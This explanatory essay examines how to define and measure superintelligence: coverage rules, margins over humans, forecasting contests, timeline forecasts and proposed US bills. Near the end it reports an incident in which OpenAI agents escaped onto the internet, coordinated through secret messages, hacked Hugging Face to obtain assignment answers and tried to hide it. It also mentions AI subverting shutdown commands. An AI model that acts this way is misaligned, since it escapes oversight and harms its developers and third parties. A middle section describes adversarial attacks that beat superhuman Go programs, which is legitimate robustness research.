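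The rules already give different results for real systems. Measured against a well-educated adult, GPT-5 averaged 57% across ten domains, with full marks in two and zero in at least one. GPT-4 also scored zero in at least one domain, so the minimum rule would show no progress between 2023 and 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total can mislead by hiding a very low score in one domain, and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

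Coverage also depends on how the examiner divides up the tasks. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) apply the word to a single field and compare people with an AI agent from Alias Robotics, the company where most of the researchers work. On 54 hacking challenges, the agent was 11 times as fast as people overall. It was faster in five of the seven categories, and slower at cryptography and at exploiting flaws in compiled programs. But when the researchers sorted the same challenges by difficulty, it was faster at only two of the five levels. The same results therefore give a coverage of 71% by category or 40% by difficulty. The overall speed advantage also depends on the easiest tasks. Without the challenges labelled "very easy", the agent would have been less than four times as fast as people.

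The right rule depends on the purpose of the definition. For judging how much work machines could take over, high coverage is enough, because a company can hire someone for the five weak tasks. For judging whether a machine could run a laboratory without people, the weakest necessary ability matters most. For a general definition of superintelligence, a sensible compromise is to require the machine to beat the champions on, say, 95% of tasks and do at least as well as the median adult on the rest. The machine in the example would fail this test, but one that came second in five fields would pass.

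### Speed of learning as a rival yardstick

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI should not be measured against human tasks. Evolution made people good at what helped them survive, and people think they are general because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him. A list of human tasks would also leave out useful things that no person can do.

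Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because nobody could test an endless list of possible skills one by one.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

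They are probably right that humans aren't general, but a comparative definition of superintelligence doesn't need them to be. It depends on whether machines have overtaken people, which can only be judged on tasks that people do. The chess example even supports using humans as the standard, because machines have passed the best human at chess.

SAI also returns to comparison with humans. Under its definition, a system must be able to exceed humans at "any task humans can do". The standard and the task set are therefore both human, and the required coverage is 100%, which is stricter than in most definitions of superintelligence. For tasks humans can't do, Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined, so someone still has to decide which ones count. Measuring learning speed also requires a set of tasks. A machine that masters any board game in an hour but never learns to negotiate has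 no single learning speed until someone decides how much each skill matters.

A measure of performance can also capture adaptation. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise the Legg–Hutter score for emphasising ability over adaptability. But an agent in that test starts without knowing which environment it is in, and a slow learner misses rewards while it works this out. Legg and Hutter state that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns.

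The criticism does apply to fixed exams, which a machine can pass without learning anything new. The simplest remedy is to add tasks that require learning. An examiner could give the machine and a group of experts a month to study a field unfamiliar to both, then compare their work.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, since every system has limited resources. If they are right, the best system in each field may be a different program. A definition should therefore specify whether a general assistant that can use a chess engine and a protein-folding program counts as one system. Such an assistant probably should count as one, provided it can choose the right program without help.

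### Physical, social and taste-based tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to test the mind, not the quality of a robot's hands and sensors. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues hold that physical abilities make a system more general but that AGI does not require them. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition limited to cognitive tasks isn't really general. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

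Superintelligence concerns intellectual tasks, so it is reasonable to leave out pure motor skill. A physicist who can't move can still do physics. But leaving out whole physical occupations would exclude too much, because surgeons and plumbers also diagnose problems and plan repairs. An examiner could test those skills by having the machine instruct a person who does the physical work.

Social skills have a stronger claim to inclusion, and Bostrom named them in 1998. The ten-domain score gives them little weight. Understanding other people's beliefs is worth 2 points out of 100, while empathy and reading faces fall within two broader categories worth 6 points together. A machine could lose all eight points and still score 92%. *Organizing Intelligence* gives cooperation much more importance by treating the ability to coordinate as separate from competence. It calls an AI "superintelligent"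 only if the AI surpasses what any mix of people can achieve on both. An AI that surpasses them in competence but coordinates badly would only be supercompetent.

Social tasks are also hard to define fairly because the result depends on the other person's attitude toward the machine. A patient may refuse to confide in a machine however well it listens, or may confide more readily because it is not a person. The definition should specify whether the people involved know they are dealing with a machine.

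For tasks that depend on taste, such as writing a poem or planning a dinner, there may be no fact about who did best. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly avoid the problem. Their examples for musical judgement include identifying the higher of two notes, which tests the ear more than taste. If taste were left out entirely, a machine could count as superintelligent while writing terrible novels. But under the minimum rule, a permanent disagreement about poetry could stop any machine from qualifying, while under a 95% coverage rule it would use up only part of the 5% of tasks that a machine need not win. It is safest to include taste-based tasks, name the judges in advance, and publish those results separately, so that readers who distrust the judges can see whether the verdict depends on them.

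## How far above the best human, and how to measure it

A machine could beat the best human in 95 out of 100 fields but only by a small margin in each, so a definition of superintelligence also has to say how much better the machine must be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligent machines, uses a scale for this instead of a word like "vastly". A *par-human* machine performs about as well as most people, better in some places and worse in others. A *weakly superhuman* machine beats every human most of the time, and most humans all of the time. A *strongly superhuman* machine beats all humans by a significant margin, and an *optimal* one performs as well as possible. On this scale, a superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

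Yudkowsky needs the "optimal" grade because performance on some tasks has an upper limit. Two adults who know noughts and crosses will draw every game, so no machine can beat them. If a definition required a large lead on every task, including this one, no possible machine could meet it.

The scale does not specify how large a "significant margin" is. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), suggested that a superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. An examiner needs a margin with units, and nobody can measure this one. A mouse scores zero on almost any test that a person can sit, and a zero does not show how far the mouse is below the person.

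### A margin in standard errors

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, grades AI systems from fixed scripts (AAI-0) to superintelligence (AAI-5). At the top level the machine faces teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, on the same tasks with the same budget. The examiner sorts the tasks into families, scores every answer between 0 and 1, and calculates a standardised margin for each family:

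$$m=\frac{\bar q_{\text{machine}}-\bar q_{\text{experts}}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator is the machine's average lead. In the denominator, $s$ is the standard deviation of that lead across tasks, and $n$ is the number of tasks in the family. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2.

Statisticians use this formula to check whether a difference is real or due to luck. It measures how sure the examiner can be that the machine is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the machine averages 0.81, the experts average 0.80, and $s$ is 0.1. With 25 tasks the margin is 0.5 and the machine fails. With 400 tasks the margin is 2 and the machine passes. With 10,000 tasks it is 10, though the lead is still only 0.01. A machine with a large lead can also fail. In a family of five tasks, the smallest that Chojecki allows, a lead of 0.3 with an $s$ of 0.5 gives a margin of only 1.3.

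The easiest fix is to leave out $\sqrt{n}$. The lead divided by $s$ is 0.1 in the first example, however many tasks the examiner sets, and 0.6 in the second. A definition could then require a minimum lead on this measure, and use Chojecki's formula separately to check that the lead isn't due to chance.

Chojecki also asks for 95% coverage, but the same condition requires a margin of 2 in every family, which makes the coverage 100%. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 95% "as a reminder". Other conditions require that the machine's rate of self-improvement hold steady or rise on at least 80% of the families, and that it keep finding and adopting new tools. A machine that surpassed every expert at everything and then stopped improving would therefore not qualify, which is odd if the question is whether it outperforms people.

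### A margin in multiples of the human range

The AI Futures Project sets the margin by the spread of ability among people. Its model requires the gap between an ASI and the best humans to be "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". "2x greater" could mean either two or three times as large, but a footnote settles it with an equation for a related milestone, which carries over to ASI:

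$$s_{\text{ASI}}-s_{\text{best}}=2\,(s_{\text{best}}-s_{\text{median}})$$

Each $s$ is a level of skill, in standard deviations above the median. An ASI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best human is the best of a million people, they are about 4.9 standard deviations above the median, and the ASI is about 14.6 above it. If skill follows a bell curve, roughly one person in $10^{48}$ is that good. The AI Futures Project defines such levels by imagining unlimited samples of people, such as from parallel Earths, so an examiner can only extrapolate to them.

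Chess is one of the few fields where the rule can be worked out in numbers, because players have Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If the players' ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of player A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 64%, a 400-point lead to 91%, and an 800-point lead to $1/(1+10^{-2})$, or about 99%.

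The best human has a rating of about 2,837, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has about 3,650 on the lists that rank engines. Stockfish therefore leads by 813 points and should score about 99% against the world's best player. Whether that meets the AI Futures rule depends on who the median professional is:

| "Median professional" | Rating | Gap to best human | Rating an ASI needs | Stockfish (3,650) |
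|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average German club player | 1,387 | 1,450 | 5,737 | fails |
| International master (minimum rating) | 2,400 | 437 | 3,711 | fails |
| Grandmaster (minimum rating) | 2,500 | 337 | 3,511 | passes |

The verdict changes at a median of about 2,430. It is also rather fragile, because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, and a 150-point error in aligning the engine and human scales would be enough to make Stockfish fail even in the last row.

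The AI Futures Project anticipated part of this problem. It defines the "median professional" as the median level that people who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, would reach if they all had professional training in the task, so the threshold doesn't depend on how many people enter a field or how good they are. Nobody has run that experiment in chess, but only a few thousand people in the world have ratings above 2,430, so it is hard to believe that the median school-leaver would get there. If training brought that person to 2,000, an ASI would need a rating of 4,511. The world's best human would score one point against such a player in about 15,000 games.

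Under the rule's detailed conditions, then, a program that no human can realistically beat probably fails. A rating of 4,511 may not even be possible, because most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and a strong opponent will sometimes find the drawing moves. A definition based on multiples of the human range needs Yudkowsky's exception for optimal play. Without it, games and other tasks with a performance ceiling will prevent every machine from qualifying.

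### Measuring past the top of the human scale

Direct competition has no maximum score, unlike an exam. If a machine is too strong for people to test, an examiner can play it against a weaker machine that people still sometimes beat. The examiner then adds the Elo difference between the two machines to the difference between the weaker machine and people. This is how engines got ratings hundreds of points above any human's. The method assumes that skill lies on a single scale, so that a player who beats the champion also beats everyone the champion beats.

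Most intellectual work has no winner and loser. For an essay or an engineering design, an examiner can show experts two pieces of work without saying which is the machine's, and ask which is better. If they prefer the machine's work 64% of the time, it leads by about 100 Elo points. Both pieces should have the same length and format, since a judge who recognises the machine's style is no longer blind. A harder problem is that experts may not recognise work better than their own. When AlphaGo played its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. The rest of the game made clear that it wasn't, but an essay has no similar result to settle the question. When the work has practical consequences, it helps to judge it again after someone has built the bridge or treated the patients.

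Yudkowsky also applies Arbital's test of a machine's estimates to its plans. If any person can find a plan that serves the machine's goal better than the one it follows, the machine is not superintelligent, even if that person could not carry it out.

Testing whether a machine is ahead of a whole profession requires problems that the profession hasn't solved, because solved problems can show only whether the machine has caught up. Nature reported on First Proof, a contest in which four teams ran AI systems on research-level mathematics problems. Three of the problems had human solutions, but no system solved any of the three. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician on the ETH team, said that in some cases the systems seemed to lack one more "critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution used. Yet AI systems have also proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove, such as the Aaronson–Ambainis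 conjecture. To measure ability from such results, the examiner has to choose the open problems in advance and count the failures, since ten proofs could come from twelve attempts or from ten thousand.

When quality is equal, the examiner can compare time and cost, which have units. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of an AI forecasting system from the company FutureSearch. Asked whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, the system read 212 sources and gave a 7% chance, in five minutes and for $8. A skilled human forecaster put the chance at between 5 and 10%. Hiring a team of such forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If two weeks is typical, the system was about 4,000 times faster than a team, with roughly no advantage in quality. This is only one question,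 and nobody will know the answer until 2040, but it shows why a definition of superintelligence has to specify whether the margin is in quality, time or cost.

### Human baselines and the forecasting contests of 2026

A margin is a lead over some measured human performance, called the human baseline, and the machine can look better or worse depending on how the examiner measures that baseline. In 2026, for example, two forecasting contests on the website Metaculus gave quite different impressions of how machines compare with people.

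The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. In the spring, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on the site then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In the interim table for 20 August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and bots were fourth and fifth. AI systems finished the contest in the top two places. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

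The other contest is FutureEval, in which Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros won by an average of 0.26 points per question. The $p$-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time.

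The contests differ mainly in who took part. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the Pros as hand-picked, while the Cup is open to "forecasters new and experienced" (Metaculus, 2026, autumn announcement). Most Cup entrants do not try very hard. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot ranked 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Everyone who beat the bot was therefore in that group, and the other thousand or so entrants only raised its percentile.

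The incentives also differ. The autumn Cup offers $5,000 in prizes, which would be less than $5 per entrant if the field were as large as in spring. A program answers every question whether or not there is prize money, and it can revise its forecasts every day while the questions are open. FutureEval does not require updates, according to Metaculus's (2026) announcement of the summer tournament, so persistence gives the bots less of an advantage there.

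The Cup also ranks individuals, while FutureEval compares teams. Bots win the Cup if any one of them comes top, and with many entrants somebody usually gets lucky. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, and a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. In FutureEval, a team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, which cancels much of the luck. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 99 questions that both teams answered. Metaculus picked the bot team using a separate set of questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions that counted.

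The Cup has only about fifty questions, which is very few for comparing forecasters. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that a forecast is a probability, but each question reveals only whether the event happened. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. The first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.22. After 50 questions, the second forecaster is still ahead more than one time in five. The first forecaster's expected lead reaches 2 standard errors only after about 340 questions.

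The same arithmetic applies to FutureEval. The Pros won the spring contest by 1.25 points, with a confidence interval from 4.87 points in their favour to 2.37 in the bots' favour. On Chojecki's formula, that win is a margin of only 0.7, compared with about 4.6 in the second quarter of 2025, when the Pros won by 20 points. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, confirming a real lead of 0.26 points would take nearly 20,000 questions. The summer result is therefore compatible with a small lead for either side, but the large human lead of 2025 has almost certainly gone.

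Even the spring tie depends on the measure used. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were nearly equal. Ranked individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four of the ten did in summer. In FutureEval, the bots were still behind the best individual Pro in both seasons but roughly level with the Pros' team average.

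Both sides should also have the same information. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. ForecastBench, another test, gives forecasters the current market price on some of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, on that test. But Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly did better. If the best people and the best machines both stay close to the same price, they will tie even if one of them has far more skill.

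A baseline can also go out of date. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim and argues that the new round of human forecasts planned for the autumn will "reset the clock" unless the design changes. The firm has a commercial interest, as does de Neufville, who works with Preseen. The paper also cites Metaculus as finding the Pros ahead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. Still, the general complaint is fair, because a new model should be compared with people working on the same questions at the same time.

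A good human baseline takes a lot of time, and automation mostly reduces the work of testing the machine. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and later to look up the answers, with an error rate of about 5%. A professional who spent an hour on each question would need most of a working year to produce one person's baseline.

Forecasting may also have a ceiling that the best people are already near. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because too much of the outcome is chance. In the example above, a perfect forecaster would score only 0.01 better than someone who was off by ten percentage points. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the bots will stop improving near the Pros' level, and no AI will be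 able to meet a definition that demands a large lead in forecasting. A couple more years of contests should settle this for ordinary questions. Alexander notes that conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, still need testing.

### Superhuman on average, and beatable

All these measurements average over the opponents and questions the examiner chose, so they can miss weaknesses that other opponents or questions would expose. KataGo, for example, is a freely available Go program, trained largely by playing against itself, that is far stronger than any professional. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for winning. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

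Human amateurs can beat the attacking program, but it beats KataGo by luring it into a rare kind of position. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounds it, and KataGo does not react until it is too late. A person of moderate strength would see the danger. More calculation helped only a little. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, far more than it normally needs to beat professionals, the attacker still won about seven games in ten.

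People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it from the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot without computer help. He also beat other superhuman Go programs the same way.

No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. A 97% score would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and KataGo is well above every professional, yet amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo also fails Yudkowsky's test in these games, because an ordinary player can point to a better move.

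Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add examples of the ring positions to its training. The second was to repeatedly train a new attacker and then retrain the program to resist it. The third was to build a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the design. Some of the defended programs held up well against the original attack, but new attackers trained against each of them won roughly 80 to 90% of their games, mostly with new versions of the ring trick.

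A professional who lost to the ring trick once would look out for it in the next game, but a program that does not learn between games can keep losing to it. It is reasonable to count this weakness against the machine, even though people have blind spots too and no human champion has to face an opponent who has practised millions of games against a frozen copy of the champion's brain. Pelrine also needed no special access to the other programs he beat. Anyone who deploys a machine to compete with people, in a market or a war, should expect opponents to study it.

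KataGo is strongly superhuman against anyone who plays normally, but not against everyone. Before accepting that a machine beats all humans by some margin, an examiner should give skilled people a copy of it and a few months to look for weaknesses, then report its score against the best of them alongside its average score. Go is an easy case for such a test because the rules determine who won. A similar weakness in a machine that negotiates contracts or reviews medical evidence could go unnoticed for much longer.

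## Turning the definition into a forecast question or a law

Forecasting sites and courts need a more precise definition of superintelligence than philosophers do, because a site eventually has to score its forecasters and a court has to convict or acquit. The definition has to give a clear answer about any particular machine, including machines that nobody had in mind when it was written.

### How Metaculus words the question

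In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the Metaculus user casens (2021) asked how long it will take to get from "weak" AGI to superintelligence. Under the question's rules, a superintelligent AI can do any task that people could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in each field. The tasks include professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and Nobel-level science. The AI may build separate machines for separate tasks, such as a robot that only plays football. It doesn't need every skill at the start, provided it can acquire any of them within seven days.

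This definition settles most of what others leave open. The human standard is the champion of each field, the date is 2021, coverage is complete, and a draw with the champion is enough. But physical tasks count, so the answer may depend more on robotics than on intelligence. An AI that had taken over all of science would still not qualify until its robots could play football as well as the best professionals.

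The starting point, weak AGI, causes more trouble. To qualify, a single system has to pass for a person in a typed conversation, answer 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It must also beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. That last condition was presumably meant to rule out memorised answers, but developers train on much of the public web, which includes many old exam papers. Commenters on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold prediction market, doubted that any developer would remove them just to meet Metaculus's condition. The market's author decided to judge the question by expert consensus instead.

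AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, but in the second half of that year Metaculus forecasters still put the median date for weak AGI at 3 September 2027. Recording weak AGI late also shortens the measured gap between it and superintelligence. If nobody runs a qualifying test until 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2030, the question will resolve at about a year, although general assistants will have been in use for much longer.

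The median gap forecast on casens' question fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in the second half of 2026. In November 2024, forecasters gave a 2.1% chance that the gap would be less than a day and a 10.7% chance that it would be more than 50 years. The latest forecast is still very uncertain, with half the probability between 8 months and almost ten years.

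A related question by Barnett (2020), *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, concerns a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions and does not have to act in the world. In October 2025 the median forecast for an oracle was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than for the full superintelligence, as expected for a system that has to do less. However, forecasters also gave a 25% chance that the oracle would take more than 159 months, compared with 135 months for the full superintelligence. The oracle's figure should be lower here too, because an AI that can do everything can presumably answer questions. The mismatch probably arose because the two groups of forecasters differed.

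Metaculus's median date for weak AGI is September 2027, and its median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is 28.1 months. Adding the two doesn't give a reliable median date for superintelligence, because medians don't generally add. Both forecasts have long tails of late dates, which probably makes the median for the total later than the sum of the medians. The sum would also put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's median for the first "general" AI system (8 November 2030), a stricter milestone than weak AGI. About 1,800 people forecast the date of weak AGI, and only 357 forecast the gap.

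*My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, also estimates the gap between human-range and superhuman AI, giving a 25% chance that it lasts less than one year, 50% less than four, and 75% less than ten. The 75% figure is close to Metaculus's, but the median is 20 months longer. One argument for a short gap is that AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level in a few years in many fields, and the distance from experts to the greatest geniuses is smaller. Chess and Go programs needed only a few years to cover that distance.

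### The AI Futures Project's dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project mostly publishes dates for *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is just short of the project's definition of superintelligence (ASI), which requires a system to be far better than those experts.

In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI was December 2030 and Eli Lifland's was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected.

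The August forecasts changed only slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an earlier milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

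A much larger change followed. The testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of them now expect an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own software research without more chips. The AI Futures Project reported that earlier, in December 2025, Lifland had given ASI a 30% chance of arriving within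 a year of automated programming and a 60% chance within three years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, describes the November forecast as predicting superintelligence in 2027, but by the group's own definitions it doesn't, because TED-AI only has to match the top experts. Tadepalli's main objection doesn't depend on the label. METR measured how much AI speeds up research in one field, AI itself. Going from one field to virtually every field may require data that AI companies can't produce in-house, and METR didn't measure how long that would take. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel did change his mind and now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

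In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether it was predicting what would actually happen or what would happen without efforts to slow AI down. Its forecasters had not all made the same assumption. They now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a successful ban on superintelligence would not prove their forecasts wrong.

In January, several newspapers introduced another confusion by comparing the group's old *most likely* year, 2027, with its new *median*. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a most likely year well before its median, so part of the reported delay came from switching statistics. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

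### When the wording moves the date by decades

The wording of a forecast question can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The AI Futures Project uses this survey to show how little agreement there is.

The survey's date for machines being able to do all occupations was 69 years later than its date for machines outperforming people at every task. It should have been no later, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that outperform people at every task can do every job. "Every possible task" is abstract, whereas "all human occupations" may make people think of a nurse or a priest, and it is easier to doubt that a machine could replace a particular person. The answers also changed a lot depending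 on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. Both dates are now mainly of historical interest, but a forecast that can move by seven decades when the question changes is a poor basis for policy.

A newer panel also gave late dates. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

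Assuming that the milestone will come this century makes the forecast dates earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that it will. Their median date under the assumption is the date by which half of that 80% has accumulated, so they give only a 40% chance of reaching the milestone by then.

Wording explains little of the difference between this panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The panel's human standard is lower (the 90th percentile rather than the top experts), which should bring the date forward. Its coverage is a little stricter, since one occupation where AI lags could delay the date, and it answered half a year before METR's estimate. Even so, a gap of about twenty years must be mostly a disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The panel's recent record is a reason to give its dates less weight, though 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2047. Todd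 (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

People may disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone, even in hindsight. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in an earlier expert survey, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur, and found it "hard and subjective" to decide when AI had first achieved each one. A forecast question therefore needs a named judge and a rule for unclear cases. The Manifold author's rule is expert consensus, which means forecasters have to predict the experts' opinions as well as the machine's abilities.

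### Two bills and a statement

A badly worded question gives forecasters a useless number, and bad wording in a law can determine whether someone goes to prison. Two American bills and one international statement define superintelligence with very different thresholds.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor. By June 2026 it had not moved beyond the Senate commerce committee. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and can potentially modify itself to get around human control.

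The definition has few direct consequences, because the bill's duties depend on computing power. Any developer that uses more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a system would have to give the Department of Energy code, training data and other materials for testing, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would then assess, among other things, whether AI is approaching superintelligence.

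A computing threshold has the advantage that a developer can check it before training starts. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

$$C\approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The drawback is that computing power is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, developers can get more ability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold slowly becomes more lenient.

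Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much tougher bill on 3 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until that agency had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that day that the full text was not yet out and the bill's level of support was unclear.

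Under the summary's definition, a system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities over "a broad range" of subjects or tasks, or if someone could "easily" modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The first condition covers AGI as well as superintelligence, because a machine that only matches people is at human level. The condition doesn't specify which humans, and "a broad range" could mean ten fields out of a thousand. It excludes chess engines and calculators but could include an ordinary chatbot.

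The press release from the senator's office that same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, defines the banned systems differently. It would ban systems that "surpass human intelligence", systems that could overthrow governments, and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The word "surpass" excludes a machine that only matches human intelligence. But the ability to subvert a shutdown command would be enough for a ban, even in a weak program, whereas under the summary the agency would remove that ability.

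The sponsors' reasons are mostly about control. They cite a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, coordinated through secret messages and broke the company's restrictions. Axios adds that the agents hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment, and tried to hide it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but have not backed up those promises. Casar wants Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control".

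Comparing an AI with humans addresses concerns about control only indirectly. The July agents were dangerous without being better than the best people at everything, and a system can equal a good accountant, doctor and translator without resisting anyone. The condition about disempowering humanity is much closer to what worries the sponsors, but it is much harder to test because nobody can let an AI attempt it.

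One argument for a low threshold is that a machine might need only hacking, planning and persuasion to overthrow a government, so a ban that applied only once it could also write the best poetry would come too late. But a low threshold would also ban useful products already on sale. A vague definition would also make a criminal ban easier for an AI company to challenge. American courts can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and when a criminal law has two reasonable readings, they tend to prefer the one that favours the defendant.

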